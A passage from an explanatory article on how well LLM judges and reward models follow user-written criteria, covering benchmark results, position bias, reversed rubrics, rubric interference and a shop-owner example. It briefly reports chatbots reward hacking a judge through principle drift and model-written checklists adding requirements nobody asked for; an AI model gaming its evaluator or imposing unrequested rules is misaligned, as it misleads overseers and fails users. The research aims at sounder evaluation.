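| RM-R1 (32B) | Two answers, writes its own criteria | 73.9 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| RewardAnything (8B) | Whole list, given a principle | 73.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 62.6 |
| R3 (14B), trained on rubrics from existing datasets | Reasons in writing, given a rubric | 67.2 | 84.9 | 77.1 | 60.9 |

On PrincipleBench, every reasoning model does worse than every scalar model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models put too much weight on correctness and too little on qualities such as clarity, because they usually start from models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems. This explanation fits Nvidia's results, in which the reasoning version beats the scalar version on both correctness benchmarks.

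The detailed scores fit this explanation less well. A model that over-weights correctness should at least do well when the principle is factual accuracy, but Nvidia's reasoning version scores 84.0 percent on those pairs, against 89.4 percent for the scalar version. The reasoning version's weakest domain is science and mathematics, at 70.8 percent. The two versions also start from different base models, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. No one has tested the explanation directly.

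The scoring rule also accounts for some of the gap. A model that compares two answers earns credit only if it picks the right one in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a model that scores each answer separately. Nvidia's own models score answers separately, so the rule does not affect them.

A more basic problem is that a model can do well on this test without seeing the principle. Nvidia's ordinary scalar model, which is given no principle, scores 89.5 percent. The version that reads the principle scores 2.1 points higher, a difference of about ten pairs out of 487. Almost everyone wants answers that are clear, accurate, relevant and free of repetition, so a model that judges general quality well can get most pairs right. On pairs about factual accuracy, the ordinary model scores slightly higher than the other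 version, at 91.5 percent. Reading the principle helps most clearly on repetition, where the version that reads it scores 100 percent and the ordinary model scores 89.7 percent, but that category seems to contain only 39 pairs.

The principles are also not new to Nvidia's models. "Clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" are among the most common words in their training principles, and "avoidance of repetition" is one of those principles. PrincipleBench therefore shows that these models can apply familiar criteria to new prompts. It offers little evidence about a criterion like the shop owner's, which includes a date and a one-sentence limit.

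### RM-Bench: an explicit preference for accuracy over style

In each RM-Bench pair, both answers come from the same language model, which removes one easy cue, and one answer contains a subtle error. The answers also vary in style, from concise to long and heavily formatted. On the hard items, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is more elaborate, so a judge that gives higher scores to long, formatted answers can do worse than chance. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a scalar model from Nvidia, gets 43.1 percent of the hard items right.

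Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything a principle that put factual correctness ahead of presentation and length, and reported that it scored 84.4 percent on the hard items. The untuned Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 69.5 percent. The researchers say they gave the other models the same principle, but they took some of the comparison scores from earlier papers that did not use it, so the models scored in those papers may have had less guidance.

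Their overall score of 86.4 percent was the highest in their comparison. The maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard then noticed that it did not equal the average of RewardAnything's scores in the four domains, which is how the benchmark defines the total:

$$\frac{76.7 + 90.3 + 75.2 + 90.2}{4} = 83.1.$$

Wang and colleagues traced RewardAnything's RM-Bench score of 86.4 to weighting each domain by its number of prompts, which gives exactly that figure. RM-Bench has 129 prompts in chat, 529 in mathematics, 228 in code and 441 in safety. The weighting raises the score because RewardAnything is strong in mathematics and safety, the two largest domains. The corrected score of 83.1 is slightly below RM-R1's 83.9, so RewardAnything's claim to the best overall result does not hold.

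The correction matters less for the effect of criteria. Averaging Qwen3-8B's four domain scores in the same way lowers its total from 75.0 to about 71, so RewardAnything still leads this base model by roughly 12 points. On the hard items, RewardAnything's corrected score is 81.5 percent, compared with 76.7 for RM-R1. With a suitable principle, a small model can be less swayed by length and formatting than much larger scalar models. However, the principle used here states exactly what the labels measure, so a user with a less common standard can't assume the same success.

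### JudgeBench and position bias

JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labeled mostly for correctness. RewardAnything scores only 62.6 percent on it, below every scalar model that Wang and colleagues tested. To find out why, they scored the two answer orders separately and found position bias, meaning that an answer's place in the prompt affects the verdict. RewardAnything was right in 77.1 percent of cases when the better answer came first and in 65.1 percent when it came second.

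Swapping the two answers changed whether the model's verdict was correct in about one pair in six. RewardAnything was right in both orders for 62.6 percent of pairs and failed in both for 20.4 percent. It was right only with the better answer first for $77.1 - 62.6 = 14.5$ percent, and only with the better answer second for $65.1 - 62.6 = 2.5$ percent, so most of the changes favoured the answer in first place.

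RewardAnything's software shuffles the candidates so that position bias doesn't always favor the same one, but any single run can still be biased. A user who judges four replies once may still get a winner that won because of where the shuffle placed it. Models that score each answer in a separate call avoid this problem because the answers have no order.

The JudgeBench scores of Nvidia's own models may not measure how faithfully the models apply a principle's meaning, because a seemingly less relevant principle gave better results. Wang and colleagues say that they gave each category of the benchmark the principle that best describes it. They used "correctness of answer" for mathematics, but for the reasoning problems they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with solving them. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scalar version's score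 on reasoning problems fell from 74.5 to 69.4 percent, and its overall score fell from 76.3 to 70.9 percent. The paper doesn't explain the choice of principles. If they were picked because they did well on the test itself, the scores would also be too optimistic.

### Single criteria and newer models

In 2026 several groups began to test judges on one criterion at a time. The judge reads an answer and a criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. The groups usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on answers that meet the criterion and its accuracy on answers that don't. A judge that always outputs yes therefore scores 50 percent, even if most answers meet the criterion.

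Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such decisions about long research reports and the logs of coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks in many steps. Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4 percent of the decisions (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements. Of the 18 language models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 on coding logs, with 89.4 percent. The human labellers averaged 94.5 and 90.5 percent against the final labels. These human scores are somewhat too high because the final labels were based on the same people's work, but the best models are clearly close to human reliability on this kind of check.

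In one of the remaining errors, the criterion was that an assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. A judge passed the answer because it kept the key secret, but the human label was a fail. Peng and colleagues found that judges often accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The invented reward model in the shop example made the second kind of error when it took off points for a vague arrival date.

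These results apply to criteria that people can verify. Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including those that depended on subjective preference. Models seem to be less reliable on more subjective criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human audit found 90.9 percent agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by each criterion's importance. The disagreements were concentrated in qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

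*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and apparently much harder test, with 3,486 decisions about whether answers follow instructions. Four language models judged each criterion. The test excludes cases on which all four agreed from the start. The easy set contains those on which they agreed after a second, closer look, and the hard set contains those on which they still disagreed but two further models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed. GPT-4o scored 84.4 percent on the easy set and 56.0 percent on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 percent, GPT-5.1 72.3, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0 and o3 84.8.

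The labelling is again circular because the top scorer helped write the labels. The other labeller, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 73.6 percent, so the advantage from labelling varies. The labels can also be wrong. When Pan and colleagues tested the labelling method on disputed cases with human labels, it was right 85.4 percent of the time. A judge that always agreed with the human annotators would score only around 85 percent on such cases, so a higher score could mean that a judge shares the labellers' mistakes.

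### Agreement among judges is weak evidence

People who combine labels from several language models assume that the models' errors are largely independent, which would make a consensus more reliable than a single label. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how far this holds for recent models. They gave identical criteria to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing an evaluation. They took 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven existing benchmarks with human labels and divided them into nine sets, seven of which mostly used graded scales.

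On all seven graded sets, the four judges agreed more with one another than with people. The measure of agreement was quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement of three levels much more than a disagreement of one. Average kappa ranged across the sets from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and human labels. More expensive models from the same three companies showed the same pattern. A benchmark labelled by consensus among such judges would have recorded many of their shared errors as correct answers.

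The largest gap appeared in essays by English learners. The three language models matched the human label in 14 to 30 percent of cases, while an individual human rater matched the other raters in 51 percent. In the human labels, 36 percent of the essays were in the top two levels, but none of the four judges placed more than about 4 percent there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how many small mistakes a top essay may contain. However, a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human label in 51 percent of cases using the same level descriptions. Human labels are also noisy. On four of the six sets that allowed the comparison, the judges agreed with the labels at least as well as individual raters did.

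A shared tendency to mark low does little harm when a user only wants the best of several answers, because subtracting a point from every candidate leaves the order unchanged. A difference in strictness between judges also does little harm if it is the same for every candidate, but an uneven difference can change which candidate wins. In *ComplexIF* (2026), judges graded the same answers from 14 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 percent of tasks, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3 percent and GPT-5.5 61.2 percent. The pass rate Claude Opus 4.6 gave exceeded GPT-5.5's by 8.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6's own answers and by 4.3 points for those of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

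In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria across eight runs, but a judge this consistent can still repeat the same mistake in every run.

### From a benchmark score to a user's own criterion

Much of the difficulty in reading these scores comes from pairs in which the criterion and general quality favour the same answer. Let $c$ be the share of pairs in which they favour different answers. A model's accuracy is then

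$$A = (1-c)\,a_{\text{same}} + c\,a_{\text{conflict}},$$

where $a_{\text{same}}$ is its accuracy on pairs where the two agree and $a_{\text{conflict}}$ its accuracy where they conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has conflicts in 10 percent of its pairs. Model X mostly ignores the criterion and gets 98 percent of the ordinary pairs and 10 percent of the conflicts right. Model Y follows the criterion and gets 88 percent of both right. X scores 89.2 percent and Y scores 88, so X looks slightly better. For a user whose criterion conflicts with common taste in half of all pairs, X falls to 54 percent while Y stays at 88.

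The shop owner could easily be such a user, since many people would prefer two or three sentences of sympathy and the owner's criterion allows only one. RABench is more informative about such cases than PrincipleBench, because the version of RewardAnything without principles falls 14 points behind on RABench, while Nvidia's two scalar models are only 2 points apart on PrincipleBench.

Some newer benchmarks contain more cases where different criteria favor different answers. For *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people judge the same answers to questions about images separately on each criterion, so one answer can win on logic and the other on avoiding invented details. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model follows one person's rubric. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the benchmark's answers have similar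 overall quality, which removes the easiest cue. Models that never see the user's profile still score above chance, so personal and general tastes evidently overlap. Six of the scalar models tested scored between 48.5 and 75.0 percent, depending on the topic.

A good benchmark score is thus a reason to try a model, especially for a factual yes-or-no criterion. It does not establish that the model will follow an unusual preference or use a graded scale as the user would. A user can check whether the model follows unusual preferences with a small set of pairs in which the criterion favours the answer that most people would like less. On 20 such pairs, model X should get about 2 right and model Y about 18, so even a set this small would distinguish them.

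## Experiments on the text of the criteria

A judge can do well on a benchmark without following the criterion, as long as the criterion and general quality favour the same answers. Researchers can test more directly whether a judge follows the criterion by keeping the answer fixed and changing the criterion's text. The judge should reverse its verdict when they reverse the criterion, but keep its verdict when they only renumber the scale or add other criteria.

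### Reversing the meaning

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They had Mistral-7B rewrite the criteria to ask for the opposite and checked the rewrites by hand. The judge then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each answer from two small models, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA, under both the original and the reversed criteria. It changed its verdict for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of LLaMA's.

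Both figures come from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The study describes no reasoning step before the verdict, so its results are weak evidence of how a reasoning reward model would perform.

In nearly all the failures, the judge also erred in the same direction, finding that an answer violated both the criterion and its opposite. This happened for 82.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 64.7 percent of LLaMA's, while the judge found both satisfied for only 0.8 and 3.1 percent. The published counts don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, but they are enough to calculate minimum rates. When the judge first ruled that an answer met the criterion, it reversed its verdict when given the opposite criterion at least 84 percent of the time for Gemma's answers and at least 69 percent for LLaMA's.

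Some of those double failures may be correct. Suppose the criterion is that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. If the reversed version is "does not tell the patient to call an ambulance", every answer meets exactly one of the two, so the verdict must change. If it is "tells the patient not to call an ambulance", an answer that never mentions ambulances fails both. The hand check confirmed that the meaning was reversed, but both versions reverse it. If many reversals were of the second kind, the low percentages overstate how often the judge failed to follow the reversed criterion.

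A companion experiment gives a clearer reason to distrust this judge. Mistral-7B wrote two answers to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7 percent of 493 such pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each answer. It reversed both verdicts in 17.8 percent of pairs. Mistral may have written some of the answers badly, but a judge this close to chance can't reliably apply a criterion or its opposite.

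Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy on unseen criteria was 80 to 88 percent, depending on which model had written the answers. This could mean that certain phrases in the criteria push the judge toward a verdict, or that some criteria are hard to meet. For example, few answers from a small model will name the correct starting dose of a second-line drug, and a classifier can learn this even if the judge's verdicts are all correct.

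### Renumbering the scale

The numbers on a rating scale are only labels for the descriptions beside them. If a rubric changes from "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent" and reverses the other levels to match, a judge that reads the descriptions will give different numbers but express the same opinion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted each score $s^{r}$ from the reversed scale back to the original one with

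$$\tilde{s}^{\,r} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^{r}.$$

On the shop owner's ten-point scale, a reversed score of 3 would become $1 + 10 - 3 = 8$.

Judges can also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, even with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers therefore ran the original scale twice and measured how often the two scores matched exactly. They subtracted from this the share of exact matches between the original and the converted scores. The difference is the extra disagreement that comes with reversal. These are the rounded results, in percent, for four of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5:

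| Judge | Original scale, run twice | Original and reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 65 | 25 |

Gemma 4 reproduces its own scores almost perfectly when the run is repeated, so reversal accounts for nearly all of its disagreement. GPT-5.4 is less consistent between repeat runs, and reversal adds little to its disagreement. Without the repeat run, the two models would look equally robust.

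Reversal added disagreement in all but one of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it added more than two percentage points in 30. It made no difference for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench. Larger models were not reliably better. Reversal added more disagreement for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 than for the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

Some criteria were affected more than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest difference on consistency, which asks whether the source text supports a summary's claims, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check an answer against something concrete. They call this a hypothesis, and their own results include a counterexample, since safety criteria were fairly explicit but among the most affected.

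For someone choosing the best of several answers, reversing the scale matters only if it changes the winner. The audit doesn't report how often this happens among answers to one prompt, but some results suggest that it sometimes does. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task, reversing the scale changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges. Averaging the original and converted scores raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs of answers, for example from 82.8 to 85.9 percent for Gemma 4 on RewardBench. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties.

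### Judging several criteria together

A user with ten criteria can ask about each in a separate call or put all ten in one prompt. The single prompt is cheaper, but the verdict on one criterion may then depend on the other nine. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it by comparing a judge's verdicts from separate calls with its verdicts from the single prompt on the same answer.

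For Qwen3-32B, the separate and joint verdicts agreed 88.7 percent of the time on individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36 percent of HealthBench conversations. One changed verdict is enough to prevent a full match, and if changes were independent, nine criteria would all match $0.887^9$ of the time, or about 34 percent. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because every tested model's verdicts agreed at least 98 percent of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation.

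Scores on graded scales were less stable. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B scored the criteria both one at a time and together, and the two scores matched 72 percent of the time. The average gap between them grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the list or adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed the scores.

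The shifts can cancel in the total score but distort the scores for individual criteria. In one example, a model had filled in a blank in a sentence about business ethics without citing a source. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged the criteria separately, but 4 and 2 when it judged them jointly. In the separate evaluation, it called the concept accurate but unsupported by a citation, while in the joint evaluation it said that the answer gave no factual evidence at all.

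Judging criteria separately does not always produce better verdicts than judging them jointly. The researchers compared both kinds of verdict with GPT-4.1's on HealthBench. Separate verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's slightly more often for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but joint verdicts agreed more often for the 8-billion model (77.3 percent versus 72.9) and for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context.

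They also trained models to make their joint evaluations resemble their separate ones. For Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, agreement between the two modes rose from 81.9 to 87.4 percent, but the joint evaluations' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3 to 73.1 percent. GPT-4.1 is only another model, so the drop doesn't prove that the joint evaluations got worse.

A newer judge with more concrete criteria showed almost no interference. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same yes-or-no question in checklists of different lengths. Its answer changed in 2.1 to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 3.2 percent on a repeat run of the same checklist. The questions were about facts in security reports rather than the quality of medical advice, so either the stronger model or the plainer questions could explain the low interference.

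### How much a criterion adds

Removing the criterion should hurt most when the correct verdict depends on it, and the two available comparisons fit this expectation. On RABench, where each label reflects a particular principle, the version of RewardAnything without principles scored about 14 points lower than the version with them. Yu and colleagues found the largest loss in code, where the score fell from 81.9 to 57.5 percent. When Liu and colleagues removed the principle-writing step from DeepSeek-GRM, its average on four benchmarks of general preference and correctness fell only from 69.9 to 67.5 percent. With voting over eight sampled evaluations, the average was still lower without principles, at 68.0 percent compared with 70.6.

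The weaker version of RewardAnything was also trained without principles, on labels whose basis it was never shown, so the gap between the two versions can't be attributed to leaving the principle out of the prompt alone. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B, given the principles, did better than the weaker version. Running the fully trained RewardAnything with a blank principle would isolate the effect of the prompt, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

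Replacing specific principles with one general principle is a milder change. Wang and colleagues trained a comparison model on a single fixed principle, helpfulness. They counted an answer as helpful only if all three annotators rated it mostly or perfectly helpful, and as unhelpful only if all three rated it lower. A model trained this way has learned one standard, so a user has no evidence that it would respond to another. Using one principle for every category lowered the JudgeBench score of Nvidia's scalar Flexible Principles model by about five points, though the principles it replaced may have been tuned to the benchmark.

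The small trial behind DeepSeek-GRM tested whether the quality of the criteria matters. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each question. Liu and colleagues then kept the principles that had led to scores matching the correct label. They tested two models with no principles, with principles each model had written itself, and with the filtered set from GPT-4o. The results, in percent, cover the Chat Hard part of RewardBench and IFEval, a test of whether answers follow instructions:

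| Model and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The filtered principles helped in every row, but the filter used the test labels, which mark the better answer. For example, a question might ask how to get from Paris to Rome, with one answer recommending the train and another recommending flying. GPT-4o might write on one attempt that a good answer considers the environment, and on another that it minimizes travel time. Both principles are sensible, but if the label favours the train, the filter keeps the first and discards the second. The surviving principle then contains a hint about which answer won, a hint that isn't available when choosing among new answers.

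The filtered gain therefore overestimates how much criteria written without knowing the winner would help. Self-written principles are a fairer comparison, and they helped in only one of the four rows. In that row, part of the rise from 64.0 to 68.0 could be due to a better writer, because Gemma switched from its own principles to GPT-4o's.

Tests with self-written principles may in turn underestimate how much a user's own criteria would help. GPT-4o had to guess what unknown annotators would prefer, and it probably already knew most of what it wrote in its principles. The shop owner can give the judge information that no model can guess, such as that one sentence of apology is enough. The RABench result suggests that such information can matter a great deal, while the DeepSeek trial suggests that a list of generic virtues such as clarity and relevance may add nothing for a strong model.

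### Priorities and wording

Yu and colleagues also tried different wordings of the principle with RewardAnything on the hard items of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long and well formatted. The model scored 82.5 percent when instructed to judge only correctness, and 81.6 percent when instructed to consider length only if two answers were equally correct. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance.

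This is a sensible response to the instruction. If a long answer with an error and a short answer without one each satisfy half of the principle, the principle doesn't determine which is better. The benchmark still labels one of them as better, so the score falls because of the principle's wording.

In a second comparison, one vague principle was simply that good responses are preferred. Another listed two objectives, "accurate and detailed". The longest ranked correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and included a rule that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. It performed best. The two-objective principle sometimes performed worse than the vague one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model having to balance competing goals on its own.

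A simpler explanation is that the wrong answer on every hard item is the more detailed one, so asking for detail favours it directly. Yu and colleagues give the objectives as "accurate and concise" when they discuss the result, and that wording would favour the correct answer, but their list of tested wordings has "detailed". If the list is right, the experiment shows that naming a quality in the criteria can lead the model to reward it at the expense of accuracy, but it doesn't show that short lists of objectives are harmful in general.

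The longest principle also had an advantage, because its final sentence describes exactly how the benchmark labels its hard items. The experiment is good evidence that RewardAnything follows an explicit priority between two qualities. But it used one model, one kind of conflict and a single wording at each level, so it can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of stating the right answer.

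### Requirements that nobody asked for

Adding a criterion that looks harmless on its own can make a checklist useless. Asgari and colleagues tested this with 72 reports on the security of 12 invented cloud computing accounts. They had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question on its checklist.

Of the correct reports, 95.8 percent passed with six handwritten questions for each account, but only 4.2 percent passed with twelve questions written by Claude Opus 5.5. Every flawed report failed with both checklists. Turning the questions into a single paragraph, asking for a score from 1 to 5 on each, or switching the judge among Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 changed the pass rates by only a few points.

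The model-written questions were not harsher in tone. They asked for things that the task had not required, such as whether the report recommended turning off anonymous access. When an answer must pass every question, small errors also multiply. Ten questions that each wrongly fail 5 percent of correct answers, independently of one another, let through only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60 percent of them, although no single question looks unreasonable.

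Relaxing the pass rule can help more than rewording the questions. On a slightly larger set of reports, another model-written checklist passed 5.6 percent of the correct reports. Allowing one "no" answer raised this to 69.4 percent, while three rounds of rewording by the model left it at 5.6 percent.

There are exceptions to the finding that criteria matter more than the judge. When the judges gave an overall score from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5 percent of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent. The models evidently apply different standards for a top score. All three come from one company and may judge in similar ways, so the experiment doesn't show that judges from different companies would agree as closely.

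Tests with human labels gave a similar but less extreme picture. RAGTruth contains summaries and answers to questions, which annotators marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. When asked for a single overall verdict, Sonnet passed 80.6 percent of the faithful texts and caught 88.1 percent of the unfaithful ones. With ten general questions about faithfulness, it caught 95.0 percent of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2 percent of the faithful ones. More than half of the faithful answers failed on one question alone, which ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports. The format did matter here, since Sonnet passed 75.0 percent of the faithful texts when it read the same ten points as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict.

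The effect on a best-of-$N$ choice depends on how the user combines the verdicts. If every question must be answered yes and a correct answer has a 4.2 percent chance of passing, four correct candidates will all fail about 84 percent of the time, assuming independence, and the user learns nothing about which is best. Adding up the verdicts avoids this, because a question that every candidate fails lowers all the totals equally. But an unnecessary question that only some candidates pass still raises their totals for something the user never wanted.

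Asking a model to improve the checklist can make it worse. Over four rounds, Opus reviewed the handwritten questions for gaps and ambiguity, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2 percent to 5.6 percent in one run and 11.1 percent in another. Most of the additions required advice on how to fix the weaknesses. When the researchers allowed only deletions and merges, the pass rate stayed high. Correct labels from outside the model revealed the problem, but test reports written by the model did not, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard and agreed with itself on at least 71 of 72.

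### Criteria written before and after reading the answers

A judge that writes its own criteria may adapt them to the answer it is scoring. In the shop example, the shortest reply says that delivery times are estimates and sends the customer to the tracking page. A judge that reads this reply before writing its criteria might write that a good reply is brief and directs the customer to accurate information, and the reply would then score well on criteria that it influenced.

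*Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this principle drift. During training, a chatbot can exploit it by producing flashy or evasive answers that lead the judge to lower its standards. The paper proposes that the judge write its criteria from the question alone and then apply them to every answer, as in CE-RM. Writing the criteria only once for each question also saves computation. The resulting reward model, IP-GRM, has 16 billion parameters.

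According to the researchers, chatbots trained with this method were more stable in training, less prone to reward hacking, and better at creative writing, safety and reasoning. These results concern training, where a chatbot has many chances to discover how to exploit the judge. It has far fewer when someone chooses once among a dozen answers. Drift also matters less when the judge is given the whole list at once, as DeepSeek-GRM is, because every candidate then faces the same criteria, although one of the candidates may still have influenced them.

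People who write criteria before seeing any answers may miss differences that matter. An owner who has never seen a reply with five sentences of apology may not think to forbid it. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research on the EvalGen tool in which people's criteria shifted as they graded. Some of that shift may be bias toward the answers at hand, and some may come from a better understanding of what they want.

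Models can generate many of the criteria that an expert would write, but they have trouble selecting the ones that matter. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for four legal review tasks from the instructions and documents alone. Lawyers had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. Together, the model's criteria covered an average of 87.6 percent of the lawyers' criteria, but the 60 that an automatic method ranked highest covered only 34.9 percent. A ranking that used the lawyers' list could reach the full 87.6 percent with 60 criteria.

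Part of the gap came from the ranking method, which ranked criteria higher when they closely resembled others in the pool, so the top 60 could include many versions of the same point. The same model also classified which criteria matched the lawyers', and no human checked the results. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a model could propose a long list and the user could pick from it, though Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test how well people would choose.

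### Rules for a user's own criterion

The shop owner's original criterion has two parts but gives no priority between them, and it doesn't mention the owner's preference for replacing a kettle over refunding it. A better version might be:

```
Compare the replies on these points, in order.

1. The reply says what the shop will do next and gives a date
   for that step. A reply that does this is always better than
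   one that does not. It need not say when a parcel will arrive.
2. If replies are equal on point 1, offering a replacement is
   better than offering a refund.
3. If they are still equal, one sentence of apology is better
   than none or several.
```

A judge that reads this correctly will pick the reply that promises a replacement tomorrow. That reply ties with the refund by Friday on the first point and beats it on the second. The explicit order is based on RewardAnything's results with accuracy and length, which may not carry over to other judges or to three points instead of two. The remark about arrival dates rules out a requirement that the judge in the invented example added on its own. Unrequested requirements did a lot of damage in the security reports, so the remark is a reasonable precaution, but none of these experiments measured the effect of such a remark by itself.

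The owner should settle the wording of the criteria before reading the candidates and use it unchanged for all of them. Replies to earlier complaints are a safer source of ideas than the current candidates, since they can reveal a missing point without favouring any current candidate. If a model helps draft the criteria, the owner should check whether a good reply needs each point it adds.

An easy way to find bad criteria is to run the draft on a batch of old replies, with a separate verdict for each criterion. Asgari and colleagues recommend looking for criteria that almost every reply fails, which requires no labels. A high failure rate may mean that a criterion is bad, but a legitimate criterion can also be hard to meet. Correcting the criteria with labelled cases is more informative.

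Judging each point of each reply in a separate call is worth trying when the points are subjective or the judge is a small model. Three points and four replies require 12 calls, while ten points and sixteen replies require 160. The owner can compare the winners from separate and joint judging on a few complaints, and use joint judging if the winners rarely differ. With separate verdicts, a program can also apply the order of priority exactly, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the points.

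For numerical scores, the highest number should mean the best reply, as most people would expect. The audit by Kim and colleagues shows that an unusual direction can change a judge's verdict, though it doesn't prove that the usual direction is more accurate. When candidates are close, one option is to score them in both directions and average the results, which takes twice as many scoring runs.

Finally, the owner can repeat the reversal experiment with an exact opposite. For the first point, this would be "The reply does not give a date for the shop's next step." Exactly one version is true of any reply, so a judge that answers no to both is wrong about one of them. Twenty old replies are enough to identify a judge that does this often. The test can't detect a judge that misinterprets "next step" the same way both times, so the owner still has to read some of the verdicts.

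## Experiments on adding scored examples

A criterion describes what the judge should look for but often doesn't specify how much to lower the score when a reply falls short. The shop owner asks for one sentence about the inconvenience, without saying whether a reply with two such sentences partly meets the requirement or misses it. The owner could add a rule, or show the judge a reply with two sentences and the score it deserves. A scored example can show what kind of reply deserves a given score, settle a borderline case, or clarify an ambiguous word, such as whether "tomorrow" counts as a date.

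The drawback of scored examples is that a single example fits many possible scoring rules. A reply that earned a 10 was a certain length, used certain phrases and offered a certain remedy, and the judge has to infer which of these features earned the score.

### Two examples for the shop's prompt

The shop's original prompt had one example, with a middling score of 5. The owner could add a high-scored and a low-scored one, both invented here:

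```
Example A has a score of 10. A customer wrote that a toaster had
arrived without its plug. The shop replied: "We are sorry about the
missing plug. We will post one tomorrow, and it should reach you a few
days later."
```

Example B, score 2. A customer wrote that a mug had arrived broken.
The shop replied: "We are so sorry about the mug. We know how
upsetting it is to open a box and find something broken. We will
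look into it."
```

Without these examples, the reply that offered a replacement kettle and the reply that offered a refund tied at 8. The replacement reply had lost two points for a vague arrival date. Example A is just as vague about arrival and still scores 10, so a judge that considers it should raise the replacement reply to 10 and break the tie.

Example B could break the tie from the other side. It earns a little credit for a next step without a date, so almost none of its score of 2 can come from the apology. A judge could infer that two sentences of sympathy miss part (b) entirely. The refund reply, which has a firm date and two such sentences, would then drop from 8 to about 5.

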